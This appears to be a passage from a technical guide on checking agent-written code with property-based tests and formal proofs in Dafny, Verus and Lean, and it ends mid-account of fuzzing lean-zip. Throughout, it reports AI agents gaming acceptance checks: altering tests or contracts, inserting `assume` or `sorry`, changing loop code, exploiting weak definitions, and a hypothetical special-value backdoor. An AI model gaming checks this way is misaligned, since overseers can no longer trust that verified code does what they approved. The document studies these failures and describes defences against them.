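Suppose a fraction p of the generated inputs exposes a fault. Each input misses the fault with probability 1 − p, so if the inputs are independent, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The test therefore finds the fault with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.001, the chance of finding the fault is about 10% after 100 inputs, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000. With Hypothesis's default of 100 inputs, the chance reaches 95% only if at least 3% of inputs expose the fault. Passing an agent's test suite with the default settings is therefore weak evidence against rarer faults, and running more inputs takes only computing time.

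The value of p depends on the generator as much as on the code. The version of `sort` that drops duplicates fails only on lists that contain a repeat. If the generator makes lists of ten numbers, picking each uniformly from all 32-bit integers, only about one list in a hundred million contains a repeat. If it picks from 0 to 9 instead, 99.96% of lists do.

A fault that affects one special value is much harder to find. If a function is wrong for only one 32-bit integer, a uniform generator has a one in 4.3 billion chance of choosing that integer on each draw. A million inputs would have about a 0.02% chance of finding the fault, and a 95% chance would take about 13 billion inputs. A generator that favors small numbers improves these odds only if the special value is small.

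Special values do turn up in practice. Kiro is a coding tool from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Its blog post *Property-Based Testing Caught a Security Bug I Never Would Have Found* describes an AI-written service for storing API keys. A test that saved a value and retrieved it again failed on its 75th input because the code mishandled JavaScript prototypes, the objects from which other objects inherit. Such bugs usually involve a reserved name such as `__proto__`. Nine random printable characters would spell that name about once in 6 × 10¹⁷ attempts, so if that was the input, the generator almost certainly included awkward names on purpose.

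A tester who suspects a special value can add it to the test by hand. An agent can also read the code for constants and limits, then set the generator to produce them. Both approaches miss a value that nobody thinks of, whether the fault it triggers is an accident or a special case that an agent wrote deliberately.

### Anthropic's property-testing agent

Finding good properties takes effort, which has limited the use of property-based testing. Maaz and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, gave this task to an agent built on Claude Code. The agent consists of a long prompt with six steps, which are to identify a target, read the code and documentation, propose properties, write Hypothesis tests, run them and examine the results, and report any failure it considers a real bug. The agent is instructed to test only properties stated in the code's documentation or comments, or implied by how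 other code uses it.

They ran the agent with Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules from 100 Python packages, and it wrote 984 bug reports at an average cost of $5.56 each. Two of the researchers then judged 50 reports, sampled from the 80% that a model had scored highest. They concluded that 56% described valid bugs and 32% described valid bugs worth reporting. Because the sample was small, the true share of valid bugs could be anywhere from 42% to 70%. The two reviewers often disagreed before they discussed the cases (kappa was 0.31, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

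Maaz and colleagues estimate the cost at $9.93 per valid bug, assuming that 56% of all 984 reports are valid. The sample excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of reports, which probably contains fewer valid bugs. If it contained none, the cost would be about $12.40. Ranking the reports was effective, since 18 of the 21 that received the maximum score under a later rubric were valid.

The team chose five bugs to report to the packages' maintainers. Maintainers merged patches for three of them:

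- NumPy's function for sampling from the Wald distribution sometimes returned negative numbers because of a rounding problem.
- A function in an AWS toolkit that splits a dictionary into chunks returned the first chunk every time.
- A function in Hugging Face's tokenizers library produced colour codes with a missing bracket.

The team also submitted a patch for a hashing function that gave every list the same hash. The fifth report was about a function that calculates the date of Easter but sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function supports more than one calendar. The agent had inferred a reasonable property from the code, but only the maintainers knew how the function was meant to behave.

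A test can also pass without checking anything. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues) describes a run in which the agent's test passed at first. The agent then checked whether the test was meaningful and noticed that it had wrapped the whole test in code that caught every error. When it removed the wrapper, the test failed and exposed a bug. In the NumPy case, the agent found the bug but proposed a wrong fix, and the researchers wrote the correct one.

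Naziri and colleagues ran the agent with Claude Opus 5 on their ten programs. They reported 180 bugs, of which maintainers had confirmed 109 and rejected 3. Other people had independently reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, which left 65 new ones. Of the 180 bugs, 24 were crashes, uncaught errors or hangs. In the other 156, the program ran normally but produced a wrong result, which no test could have detected without a property to check it against.

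These figures describe bugs that survived several rounds of filtering. In a separate experiment, Naziri and colleagues examined 30 randomly chosen failures of the agent's tests and found that only 9 were real bugs. In the other 21, the test checked for behavior that the program had never guaranteed. An agent that must make such tests pass before it can finish may change correct code to satisfy a property that is too strong.

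### Properties from the requirements

Anthropic's agent looks for places where code contradicts its own stated behavior. That works for mature libraries, but an agent that misunderstands the requirements may write new code that consistently follows the misunderstanding. Shukla and colleagues therefore had an agent write its properties from the requirements before reading the code, and compared it with a version of Anthropic's agent that was given only the code. Both agents used Claude Opus 5 to test 25 applications that coding agents had built from written requirements.

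The agent that started from the requirements wrote 566 tests and found 126 candidate bugs. The one that saw only the code wrote 1,384 tests and found 113. Only 70 of these bugs were found by both, so each agent missed many that the other found. For example, an application like GitHub was required to move a branch forward with each commit (a saved set of changes) and never overwrite history. A test derived from these requirements had several users commit at once, and some commits that the application had accepted were missing from the branch. The code contained no comment or lock that would have suggested this test. The agent that saw only the code found that some pages of a shop checked for malformed quantities while others crashed on them.

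A property taken from code can lead an agent to propose a wrong repair, as happened with a Discord-like application. Its requirements allow a member with the right permission to remove another member of equal rank. The server followed that rule, but the code that decides whether to show the "remove" button did not. Both agents noticed the mismatch, but the one that had seen only the code proposed changing the server to match the button. That change would have made the agent's test pass but broken the requirement.

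In this study, a model judged which bugs were real, though the researchers agreed with it on all 25 they checked by hand. The two agents also had different prompts. In a more closely matched comparison, properties written from the requirements alone exposed fewer bugs than properties written from the code alone. The case for starting with the requirements therefore depends more on the kind of bugs this finds than on how many.

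Kiro, the AWS coding tool, builds this approach into its workflow. The user describes a feature, and Kiro writes requirements in a fixed sentence pattern called EARS, in which the system "shall" do something under a stated condition. According to Kiro's *Correctness with Property-based tests*, the tool then identifies which requirements it can test and turns them into properties. One such property is that, for any user and any car, adding the car to the user's favourites makes it appear in their list. Kiro generates hundreds or thousands of cases for each property and shrinks any that fail. For bug fixes, *Bugfix Specs* describes property tests that confirm that the bug is reproducible, that the change fixes it and that nothing else has broken.

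One reason for these tests, according to Kiro's launch announcement, is that models often "game" a task by changing the tests instead of the code. Property tests don't remove that risk, because when one fails, Kiro can change the code, the test or the requirement. The user should check which one changed. Property tests are also optional by default, so anyone relying on them for acceptance has to make sure they ran. The documentation also warns that an overly weak property will pass while the behaviour is still wrong.

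### Property failures as feedback

Telling a model which property its code violated can also help it repair the code. He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PGS*, compared two ways of describing the same failure to a model. One gave the input, the expected output and the actual output. The other described the failure as a violation of a general property, such as the rule that a number's prime factors must multiply to that number. On hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks, the models' first attempts solved 28.1%. One round of repair raised this to 32.0% when models saw the input and outputs, and to 36.2% when they saw the violated property.

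Short counterexamples also helped. Averaged over three models, feedback with the longest failing input raised the success rate on easy problems by 9.1 percentage points, while feedback with the shortest raised it by 13.2. On hard problems, the gains were 2.2 and 4.0 points. Shrinking failing inputs is therefore useful to models as well as people, at least to the older open models in this experiment.

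In the full system, a model writes properties from the problem description, and the system discards any that contradict the problem's example tests. This removes some properties that are too strong, since they reject an answer known to be right. A property that is too weak agrees with every example, so the system keeps it. If wrong code satisfies that property, the model receives no failure that it could use to fix the code.

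## Postconditions proved for every input in Dafny, Verus and Lean

A property-based test can miss a fault that only one special value triggers, because it tries a limited number of inputs. A verifier treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra, and accepts the code only with a proof that the postcondition holds for every input. Dafny is a programming language designed for verification, and Verus adds verification to Rust. Both find most of the proof automatically. In Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant, the programmer or agent must supply the proof.

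### From code to a formula

Dafny and Verus turn the code and its contract into logical formulas. The classic way to do this uses weakest preconditions, which Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1975. The weakest precondition of a program C for a postcondition Q, written wp(C, Q), is the least restrictive condition on the starting state that guarantees that C ends with Q true. For `x := x + 1` and the postcondition x > 5, it is x + 1 > 5, which simplifies to x > 4. Three rules cover most code without loops:

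```
wp(x := e, Q)               =  Q with e in place of x
wp(C1; C2, Q)               =  wp(C1, wp(C2, Q))
wp(if b {C1} else {C2}, Q)  =  (b ⇒ wp(C1, Q)) ∧ (¬b ⇒ wp(C2, Q))
```

The verifier starts from the postcondition and works backwards to the first line. If the contract's precondition is P, the code meets the contract when P ⇒ wp(C, Q) is true for all values of the variables. This formula is called a verification condition or proof obligation. Real verifiers use more compact versions of the rules but follow the same principle.

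The rules could treat a loop of exactly ten passes as ten copies of its body, but the number of passes usually depends on the input, so loops need an invariant, as in Hoare's division program. After the loop, the verifier can use only the invariant and the fact that the loop test is false to reason about the variables that the loop changes.

### A worked proof: the maximum of a list

This Dafny method finds the largest number in a list:

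```
method Max(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < |a| && a[k] == m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |a|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |a|
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The precondition rules out the empty list, which has no maximum. The postconditions require m to be at least as large as every element and to be one of the elements. The invariants are the same two conditions applied to the elements before position i. For [3, 7, 5], the pair (i, m) takes the values (1, 3), (2, 7) and (3, 7), and the invariants hold at each stage.

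Write n for the length of the list and I(i, m) for the three invariants together. The verifier has to show that one pass through the loop preserves I(i, m), so it works backwards through the body. The last statement, `i := i + 1`, changes the goal to I(i + 1, m). The `if` then splits that goal in two. When a[i] > m, the new value of m is a[i], so I(i + 1, a[i]) must hold. Otherwise m stays the same and I(i + 1, m) must hold. With the start, the exit and two safety checks that Dafny adds, the obligations are:

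| What must be shown | Formula | Why it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The invariant holds at the start | n > 0 ⇒ I(1, a[0]) | a[0] is the only element before position 1 |
| A pass that finds a larger element preserves it | I(i, m) ∧ i < n ∧ a[i] > m ⇒ I(i + 1, a[i]) | Earlier elements are at most m, which is less than a[i] |
| Any other pass preserves it | I(i, m) ∧ i < n ∧ a[i] ≤ m ⇒ I(i + 1, m) | The new element is at most m |
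| The postconditions hold at the end | I(i, m) ∧ i ≥ n ⇒ both `ensures` lines | i ≤ n and i ≥ n, so i = n |
| Every index is in range | n > 0 ⇒ 0 < n, and I(i, m) ∧ i < n ⇒ 0 ≤ i < n | Immediate |
| The loop ends | i < n ⇒ 0 ≤ n − (i + 1) < n − i | The distance to the end shrinks and never falls below zero |

Because of the last row, Dafny proves total correctness unless the code explicitly opts out, so a program that loops forever cannot pass.

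### What the solver does, and why it fails

Dafny and Verus pass their proof obligations to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, normally Z3. The theories are built-in rules for things like integer arithmetic. For each obligation, the solver looks for values that would make it false. If it shows that none exist, it has proved the obligation.

Part of the obligation in the second row of the table is that a[j] ≤ a[i] for every position j ≤ i. If this were false, some position j ≤ i would have a[j] > a[i]. If j < i, the invariant gives a[j] ≤ m, and m < a[i], which is a contradiction. If j = i, then a[i] > a[i], which is impossible. So this part of the obligation is true for lists of any length and any contents.

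Suppose an agent changes the test to `if a[i] > m && a[i] != 77777`. Random 32-bit inputs would almost never expose this fault. But the proof must now cover passes that leave m unchanged when a[i] = 77777, and the obligation is false for the list [0, 77777] with i = 1 and m = 0. No solver can prove a false statement, so Dafny rejects the method.

Dafny also rejects correct code if the invariants are too weak. Without the third invariant in `Max`, the solver cannot rule out i = 3 and m = 1000 for the list [3, 7, 5]. The program never reaches that state, but the state satisfies the two remaining invariants and breaks the second postcondition.

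A third cause of failure is that the solver can't always prove a true obligation. Conditions with `forall` and `exists` range over infinitely many values, and the solver uses heuristics to choose which ones to try. In the argument above, it had to apply the invariant to position j. No procedure can decide every formula this general, so the solver sometimes stops without an answer or runs out of time. When an obligation fails, the agent therefore has to work out whether to change the code, strengthen an invariant or add a hint for the solver.

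Dafny checks each method separately and, when a method calls another, uses only the called method's contract. If the contract for `Max` lacked its second postcondition, code that relied on m being in the list would fail to verify, even though `Max` returns the right number. Such failures tend to reveal weak contracts on inner functions. The outermost function has no verified caller, so nothing exposes a weakness in its contract.

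In Verus, the contract for `Max` looks much the same, but Verus also requires a proof that no calculation overflows, because Rust's integer types have an upper limit and Dafny's `int` does not. For `i + 1`, this follows from `i` being less than the list's length. A function that adds up a list is harder to verify because the total can overflow. Verus rejects the addition until the contract limits the inputs or the code handles the overflow.

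### Lean: a theorem about the function

In Lean, the specification can be a theorem about an ordinary function. Here is a maximum function with its specification, and `sorry` in place of the proof:

```
def maxOf : Int → List Int → Int
  | x, []      => x
  | x, y :: ys => max x (maxOf y ys)

theorem maxOf_spec (x : Int) (xs : List Int) :
    maxOf x xs ∈ x :: xs ∧ ∀ y ∈ x :: xs, y ≤ maxOf x xs := by
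  sorry
```

The function takes the first element x separately from the rest of the list, xs, so nobody can call it on an empty list. The theorem states that the result is in the list and that no element is larger.

The proof is by induction on the list. If xs is empty, the result is x, which is the only element. Otherwise, xs is y followed by ys, and the proof may assume the theorem for this shorter list. The result is the larger of x and the maximum of the shorter list, so it is one of the elements and at least as large as all of them. The assumption about the shorter list plays the same role as the loop invariant in Dafny.

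A person or agent writes such a proof with tactics, which are commands such as "use induction on xs" or "simplify". The tactics build a proof term, a complete record of the argument in Lean's own logic, and a small program called the kernel type-checks it. However, the kernel accepts axioms without proof, as the Ethereum Foundation notes in its analysis of a Lean verification project, so whoever accepts a Lean proof should also check which axioms it uses.

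Because the kernel checks everything, nobody has to read the proof or trust the tactics or the agent that chose them. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes an extreme case from November 2026. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, found with Claude, in about 17 million lines of Lean. No person could read that much, but the organisation that develops Lean ran the proof through the checker and declared "full confidence" in the result a day later. People still have to read the statement of the theorem, and an agent with access to the file could change it. Axiom, a startup that verifies software with Lean, guards against this with a comparator, a tool that checks that the agent proved the theorem it was given.

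### Automation, error messages and trust

For an agent, the main advantage of Dafny and Verus is that it has to write less proof. For `Max`, the solver needs only the three invariants. Lean has automatic tactics too, but its proofs generally contain many more explicit steps. Lean gives better feedback, though. When a proof is incomplete, Lean shows the proof state, which lists what the proof has established and what remains to be shown. Dafny gives the line of the failed obligation and the condition it couldn't prove, but usually not where the solver got stuck. If the solver ran out of time, the message is even less useful to an agent.

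Solvers also make acceptance less stable. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes memory-handling code that he proved seven years earlier in SPARK, a verifiable version of the language Ada. The unchanged code was still correct but no longer verified with the latest prover, which used different search heuristics. Fixing this meant rerunning the failing checks with longer time limits and adding assertions to guide the prover. Ochem, who works for the company that sells SPARK tools, estimated this at several days of work and gave it to a coding agent. A project that uses verification as an acceptance criterion should therefore keep the verifier version and time limit the same. Upgrades can also break Lean proofs, but mostly because a tactic or library has changed, since rechecking a finished proof term involves no search.

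The two approaches also differ in what a user has to trust. For Dafny and Verus, this includes the program that turns code into formulas and the solver, which is large and complicated. For Lean, it is mainly the kernel. Lean has had bugs, but as the Hindustan Times explains, there are kernels written in several programming languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. The advantage is smaller when the code isn't written in Lean, because another program must translate it. Axiom lists that translation and the specification among the parts that people need to review. The proof also doesn't cover the software that runs the program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, reports a memory fault in Lean's runtime.

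### The vericoding benchmark of September 2025

Bursuc and colleagues coined "vericoding" for generating verified code from a formal specification, in contrast to "vibe coding" from a prose description. Their benchmark contains 12,504 specifications, 6,174 of them new. They took tasks from earlier verification benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of numerical libraries, removed any existing code and proofs, and used language models to translate specifications between languages.

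In one task, the model must write a function that adds two binary numbers stored as lists of 0s and 1s. The task file defines what counts as a valid list and how to convert a list to an ordinary number. The postcondition requires the result to be a valid list whose value equals the sum of the inputs' values. The model has to invent the carrying procedure and prove that it works.

The researchers dropped faulty and duplicate tasks and gave the rest to nine models, with five attempts at most tasks:

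| Language | Specifications | Tasks scored | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | about 2,330 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,334 | 2,166 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 2,361 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

People usually quote the figures in the last column (82%, 44% and 27%). For those figures, most tasks got up to 45 attempts across nine models, so the column for the best single model is closer to what one agent could have done at the time.

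The Lean row leaves out 4,006 tasks from the FVAPPS collection because their specifications are weaker and allow more trivial solutions. GPT-5 solved 38.0% of them, about twice its score on the other Lean tasks. The two sets of tasks differ in other ways too, but a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how demanding the specifications are.

Success rates differ widely between the languages, even on similar problems. On tasks derived from HumanEval, at least one model succeeded on 93% in Dafny, 26% in Verus and 8% in Lean. Bursuc and colleagues attribute the Verus results partly to overflow checks and to poor translations between the number types Verus uses for specifications and for running code. They suspect that the models had learned Lean mainly from mathematics. Their setup also showed a model Lean's proof state only five times per task, whereas a person sees it continually.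 In all three languages, the models wrote code easily but struggled with the proofs.

#### Adding a prose description

Bursuc and colleagues also tested whether adding a description in ordinary language helps. With the description, the share of tasks solved by at least one model fell from 87.3% to 86.6% on 157 Dafny tasks from VERINA, and from 46.8% to 37.8% in Verus. They found no statistically significant improvement and did not extend the test to the full benchmark.

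The experiment shows that a prose description doesn't help models find proofs, but this is no reason to withhold the original request from an agent. A task counts as solved when the code satisfies the formal specification, which the model can already see. If that specification is too weak, the description might lead the model to write the program the user wanted instead of a trivial one, but both would count as successes.

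#### Weak specifications among the solved tasks

Bursuc and colleagues inspected five randomly chosen successful solutions for each language and source. Roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of the original. Where Dafny specifications were weak, the models gave trivial solutions. The researchers treat these as correct answers to a different task from the one intended. That is right for a benchmark of proof-writing, but it doesn't help a user who wanted the original task done.

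The sample had only about 120 solutions, so 9% is about 11 specifications. It also covered only solved tasks. Weak specifications are easier to satisfy, so they are probably less common in the benchmark as a whole. But the share among solved tasks is the relevant one for deciding whether to accept verified code.

### Proof results in 2026

The 2025 scores are now out of date, but progress was fast even then. On an older set of 782 Dafny programs, where the model is given the code and only has to add what the proof needs, the best result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% with Claude Opus 4.1. Faria and colleagues reached 98.2% in 2026. Their programs also came with code, so the 89% is the best figure to compare with theirs, but the comparison is rough because the programs were different.

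The change in Lean has been greater. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the formal methods company Galois, found that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps but needed a person as "project manager" for the whole proof. In 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude agents had written a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. It has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded with a platform that stored the theorem statements in a graph, from which they chose what to prove next. People gave only occasional short instructions. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and a comparator confirmed that its final statement matches the one in Lean's mathematics library.

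None of this work repeats the vericoding benchmark, so it gives no new percentages for Verus or Lean. But models that can write such a proof would probably score above 27% on tasks that, according to Bursuc and colleagues, typically need fewer than 100 lines of code. The remaining difficulty is writing the specification. Mathematicians have agreed for centuries on what Fermat's Last Theorem states, but Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that someone must first specify how an application should behave, and that its designers cannot anticipate everything that will happen once people use it.

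### Security proofs for 123 open-source libraries

The largest application of these methods to existing software so far avoids most of that difficulty by proving a much simpler property. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a software verification company.

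The specifications came from fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. The 123 libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs such tests on open-source software, so each library already had entry points where a test could feed in data. Claude turned the expected outcome of these tests into a formal statement. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the statement is that the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion, for every input under 64 MB. Claude proved it for 239 entry points in a few weeks.

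The kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, checked the proofs, which cover machine code for RISC-V processors. Because they cover the compiled code, they don't depend on the compiler being correct. However, they assume a single-threaded program with all its libraries built in, a model of how Linux behaves, and a fixed amount of memory. They don't automatically apply to the same library when it is compiled for another processor or used by several threads at once.

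The total in the title of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, works out at about 750,000 lines per entry point. Nobody wrote proofs on that scale by hand for ordinary libraries. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that the effort found hundreds of hidden bugs, including a vulnerability in the widely used XML parser libexpat. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. A proof has to cover such a case, which a fuzz test is very unlikely to reach.

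Claude also repaired bugs and proved the property for the repaired code. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no changes and the specifications of targets that Claude could not prove, and has invited others to check the work. Because some targets remained unproved, the 239 successes alone do not give a success rate.

These properties are deliberately narrow acceptance criteria. They rule out a class of faults that attackers exploit, but they don't require an image decoder to produce the right picture or an XML parser to read a file correctly. A parser that ignored its input and exited at once would satisfy them. This matters little for a mature library whose behaviour has been tested in other ways for years, but it matters more for the repairs, because a patch could remove the crash by removing a feature and the proof would still pass. For new code from an agent, a proof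 that it never crashes usefully adds to a specification of what the code should do, but cannot replace one.

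## What a passing proof depends on

When a verifier accepts a file, it has established that the code in that file meets the contract written there. A person can accept the code on that basis only if four other conditions hold: the contract is the one they approved, the proof does not rest on unproved assumptions, the code that runs is the code in the proof, and the verifier has no fault that lets a false proof through. When one of these conditions fails, there is often no error message, so each needs its own safeguard.

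### Keeping the approved contract

An agent that can edit the contract can make a failing proof pass by either fixing the code or weakening the contract, and the verifier reports the same success in both cases. For example, the agent could delete the sorting contract's requirement that the output contain the same elements as the input, then write code that always returns an empty list.

Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, measured how often models change a contract when nothing stops them. They gave 303 C functions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and asked for everything that VeriFast, a verifier for C, needs to prove the functions correct. Each function came in three versions. One described the intended behaviour in comments, another stated it as a formal contract, and the last added technical conditions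 that VeriFast needs, such as limits on integers. The researchers then compared the preconditions and postconditions in all 2,727 outputs with the originals:

| Version given to the model | Equivalent | Strengthened | Weakened | Otherwise changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments in ordinary language | 649 | 103 | 114 | 43 |
| Formal contract | 859 | 25 | 2 | 23 |
| Formal contract with technical conditions | 867 | 18 | 0 | 24 |
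| Total | 2,375 (87%) | 146 (5%) | 116 (4%) | 90 (3%) |

The 4% total overstates how often models weakened a contract they were given. When they started from a formal contract, they weakened it in two of 1,818 outputs. In the other 114 of the 116 cases, the model had only comments to work from, and the formal contract it wrote captured less than the comments described. Those cases were also hard to judge, and agreement between the reviewers was only fair (kappa = 0.38).

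Not all the "strengthened" outputs are harmless. Fan and colleagues count them as preserving the intended behaviour, but a stronger precondition lets the code handle fewer inputs, and their categories don't separate preconditions from postconditions. The models also changed what the code does in 246 outputs (9%). More than half of those changes caused compile errors, which are easy to notice. Most of the others were small edits, such as adding or deleting an `if` statement.

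These rates are a poor guide to current agents because the models are old and each answered once, without seeing the verifier's errors. An agent in a loop makes many attempts and could change the contract after each rejection. One weakened contract is enough to let wrong code through, so it makes sense to lock the contract whatever the rate.

The usual way to keep an agent from changing protected text is to compare that text before and after the agent's work. *TLA-Verus* (2026), a system in which agents write proofs for Verus, does this with a tool called lynette, which parses the original file and the agent's file, removes the proof annotations from both, and requires everything else to be identical, including the signatures, the `requires` and `ensures` clauses and the executable code. If the task includes writing code, the comparison must skip only the function bodies the agent was asked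 to write.

A simpler alternative is to hash the specification, which produces a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026), which tests whether Lean proofs still work after someone restructures the code, hashes the marked specification regions of each file. Hashing rejects harmless reformatting, which a parser can ignore. With either method, the original specification and the comparison script must be stored where the agent cannot change them.

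Code that the agent was not asked to change needs the same protection. In an example from *DafnyPro* (2026), a model received a Dafny loop and had to supply only its invariants. It changed the starting value of the loop's counter from a + 1 to a, then wrote an invariant for the altered loop.

#### Definitions behind the contract

A contract's meaning can also change while its text stays the same. Suppose the sorting contract were written as `ensures Sorted(b)`, with `Sorted` defined elsewhere in the project. If someone changed that definition so that every list counted as sorted, the `ensures` line would look the same but require nothing. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, cites a group of agents for which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition. The comparison therefore has to cover every definition the contract uses, directly or indirectly.

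#### When the contract needs to change

Sometimes the original contract is wrong or incomplete, and correct code cannot verify until the contract changes. For example, the Verus function that adds up a list may need a limit on its inputs. Fan and colleagues object to locking the contract because it prevents the model from making necessary changes. But the agent can still stop and propose the change, and the person can decide whether to accept the narrower task.

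If the contract is right, locking it still leaves the agent a lot of freedom to change the implementation. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes how agents sped up lean-zip, a compression library written and proved in Lean. They rewrote the implementation repeatedly, and Lean rechecked the proof after each change. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a Rust implementation, although other libraries were faster than both.

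### Rejecting unproved assumptions

Verification languages include constructs that make the verifier accept a claim without proof. These are legitimate when a proof depends on facts about hardware or outside libraries that nobody can prove within the program. They become a problem when an agent uses one for the claim it was supposed to prove. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* (2026) describes a function that must report whether every number in a list is below a threshold. The model wrote a plausible loop, then had Verus assume the fact that the postcondition required.

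An acceptance check should look for these kinds of construct:

| Kind | Examples | What goes unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder for a missing proof | `sorry` in Lean, `admit` in Verus | The claim it stands under |
| Free assumption | `assume` in Dafny and Verus | The assumed fact |
| Added axiom | `axiom` in Lean and Verus | The axiom, and everything that relies on it |
| Verification switched off | `external_body` in Verus, `{:verify false}` in Dafny | Whether the function's body meets its contract |
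| Unrestricted function | `partial` and `unsafe` in Lean | Among other things, whether the function ever returns |

*TLA-Verus* rejects constructs that introduce unproved assumptions only if they appear in the agent's file but not in the original, because some projects use them legitimately. It ignores comments. A plain text search, such as the one in the vericoding benchmark, is easier to write but can miss an assumption that enters through a macro or an imported file.

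People also leave assumptions in proofs without intending to cheat. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) reports that a first, hand-written Verus proof for a linked list contained nine `assume` statements. These statements assumed that every node is still reachable after an operation changes the list, which is much of what a user of a linked list would want proved. Whoever accepts such a proof should read its remaining assumptions as part of the contract.

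#### Lean's axiom listing

Lean can report everything that a theorem assumes. The command `#print axioms`, followed by the theorem's name, lists each axiom used in its proof or in the proof of any theorem it relies on. This matters because Lean's editor marks a theorem as proved even if it depends on another theorem whose proof is missing. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains how to read the result:

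- `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound` are standard axioms of Lean's logic, and harmless.
- `sorryAx` means that a proof is missing somewhere.
- `Lean.trustCompiler` means that the proof relies on the result of running compiled code, so Lean's compiler has to be right as well. Since version 4.29, Lean's own tactics have added a separate axiom for each such computation instead.
- Any other name is an axiom that someone added, and the theorem is only as reliable as that axiom.

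The listing is quick enough to run on every file. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* applied it to 881 proof files and found no axioms beyond the three standard ones. A larger project shows why it should run automatically. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a Lean proof of a result in quantum complexity theory. In April 2026, the team found that one component had no proof and that `sorryAx` had spread to the theorems that depended on it. They then made the build fail whenever an unexpected axiom appears.

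An axiom listing does not include assumptions in the theorem's own statement. A theorem that assumes its conclusion is easy to prove and needs no extra axioms. The same project therefore has a script that compares each theorem's hypotheses with its conclusion and fails the build if they look too similar. If a person wrote the statement and the agent cannot change it, this problem doesn't arise.

#### Independent re-checking

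Lean tactics are programs that can do almost anything while Lean builds a file, including changing how Lean reads a theorem or tampering with other files. The Lean Language Reference recommends different checks for honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, and for malicious ones, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second group. Most agents may not be trying to deceive, but a user who hasn't read a proof has no grounds for assuming good faith.

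The tool lean4checker protects against some of these problems by reading the finished proofs from disk and passing them through the kernel again. This catches theorems that a tactic added without a check. For stronger protection, there is the comparator, the tool that checks whether an agent proved the right theorem. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, it works as follows:

1. The user writes the theorem in a trusted file, with a placeholder for the proof.
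2. The comparator builds the agent's file in a sandbox, which restricts the files that the build can change.
3. It exports both files to a simple format and checks that the theorem and all the definitions it uses are the same in both.
4. It checks that the proof uses only axioms on a list that the user has approved.
5. It passes the proof through Lean's kernel and, if the user wants, through nanoda, a separately developed kernel written in Rust.

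With software, the trusted file usually cannot contain everything, because the theorem is about a function the agent has yet to write. The comparator checks the function's name and type, but only the theorem constrains what it computes. Reservoir warns that when a task leaves such gaps for the solver to fill, the solution always needs a further reviewer. For example, a task might ask the solver to settle a conjecture by filling in "true" or "false" and proving that the conjecture is equivalent to that answer. The solver could pass by filling in the conjecture itself, since any statement is equivalent to itself.

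### The compiler and runtime under verified code

A proof in Dafny, Verus or Lean is about source code, which a compiler turns into a running program. In Lean, the attributes `implemented_by` and `extern` can also replace a function with another one in the compiled program, while the proof remains about the original. Reservoir's *SafeVerify* describes another tool for comparing Lean submissions with a trusted file. It says the tool's checks do not catch these attributes and suggests scanning the source code separately.

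The compiled program also relies on a runtime, the supporting code that manages memory and reads files. The lean-zip library shows why this can matter for a proof. Ten agents wrote it, and one of its main theorems states that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data. The researcher behind kirancodes.me had a Claude agent look for faults in the code, after removing the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not assume there were none. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, testing about 105.8 million inputs.

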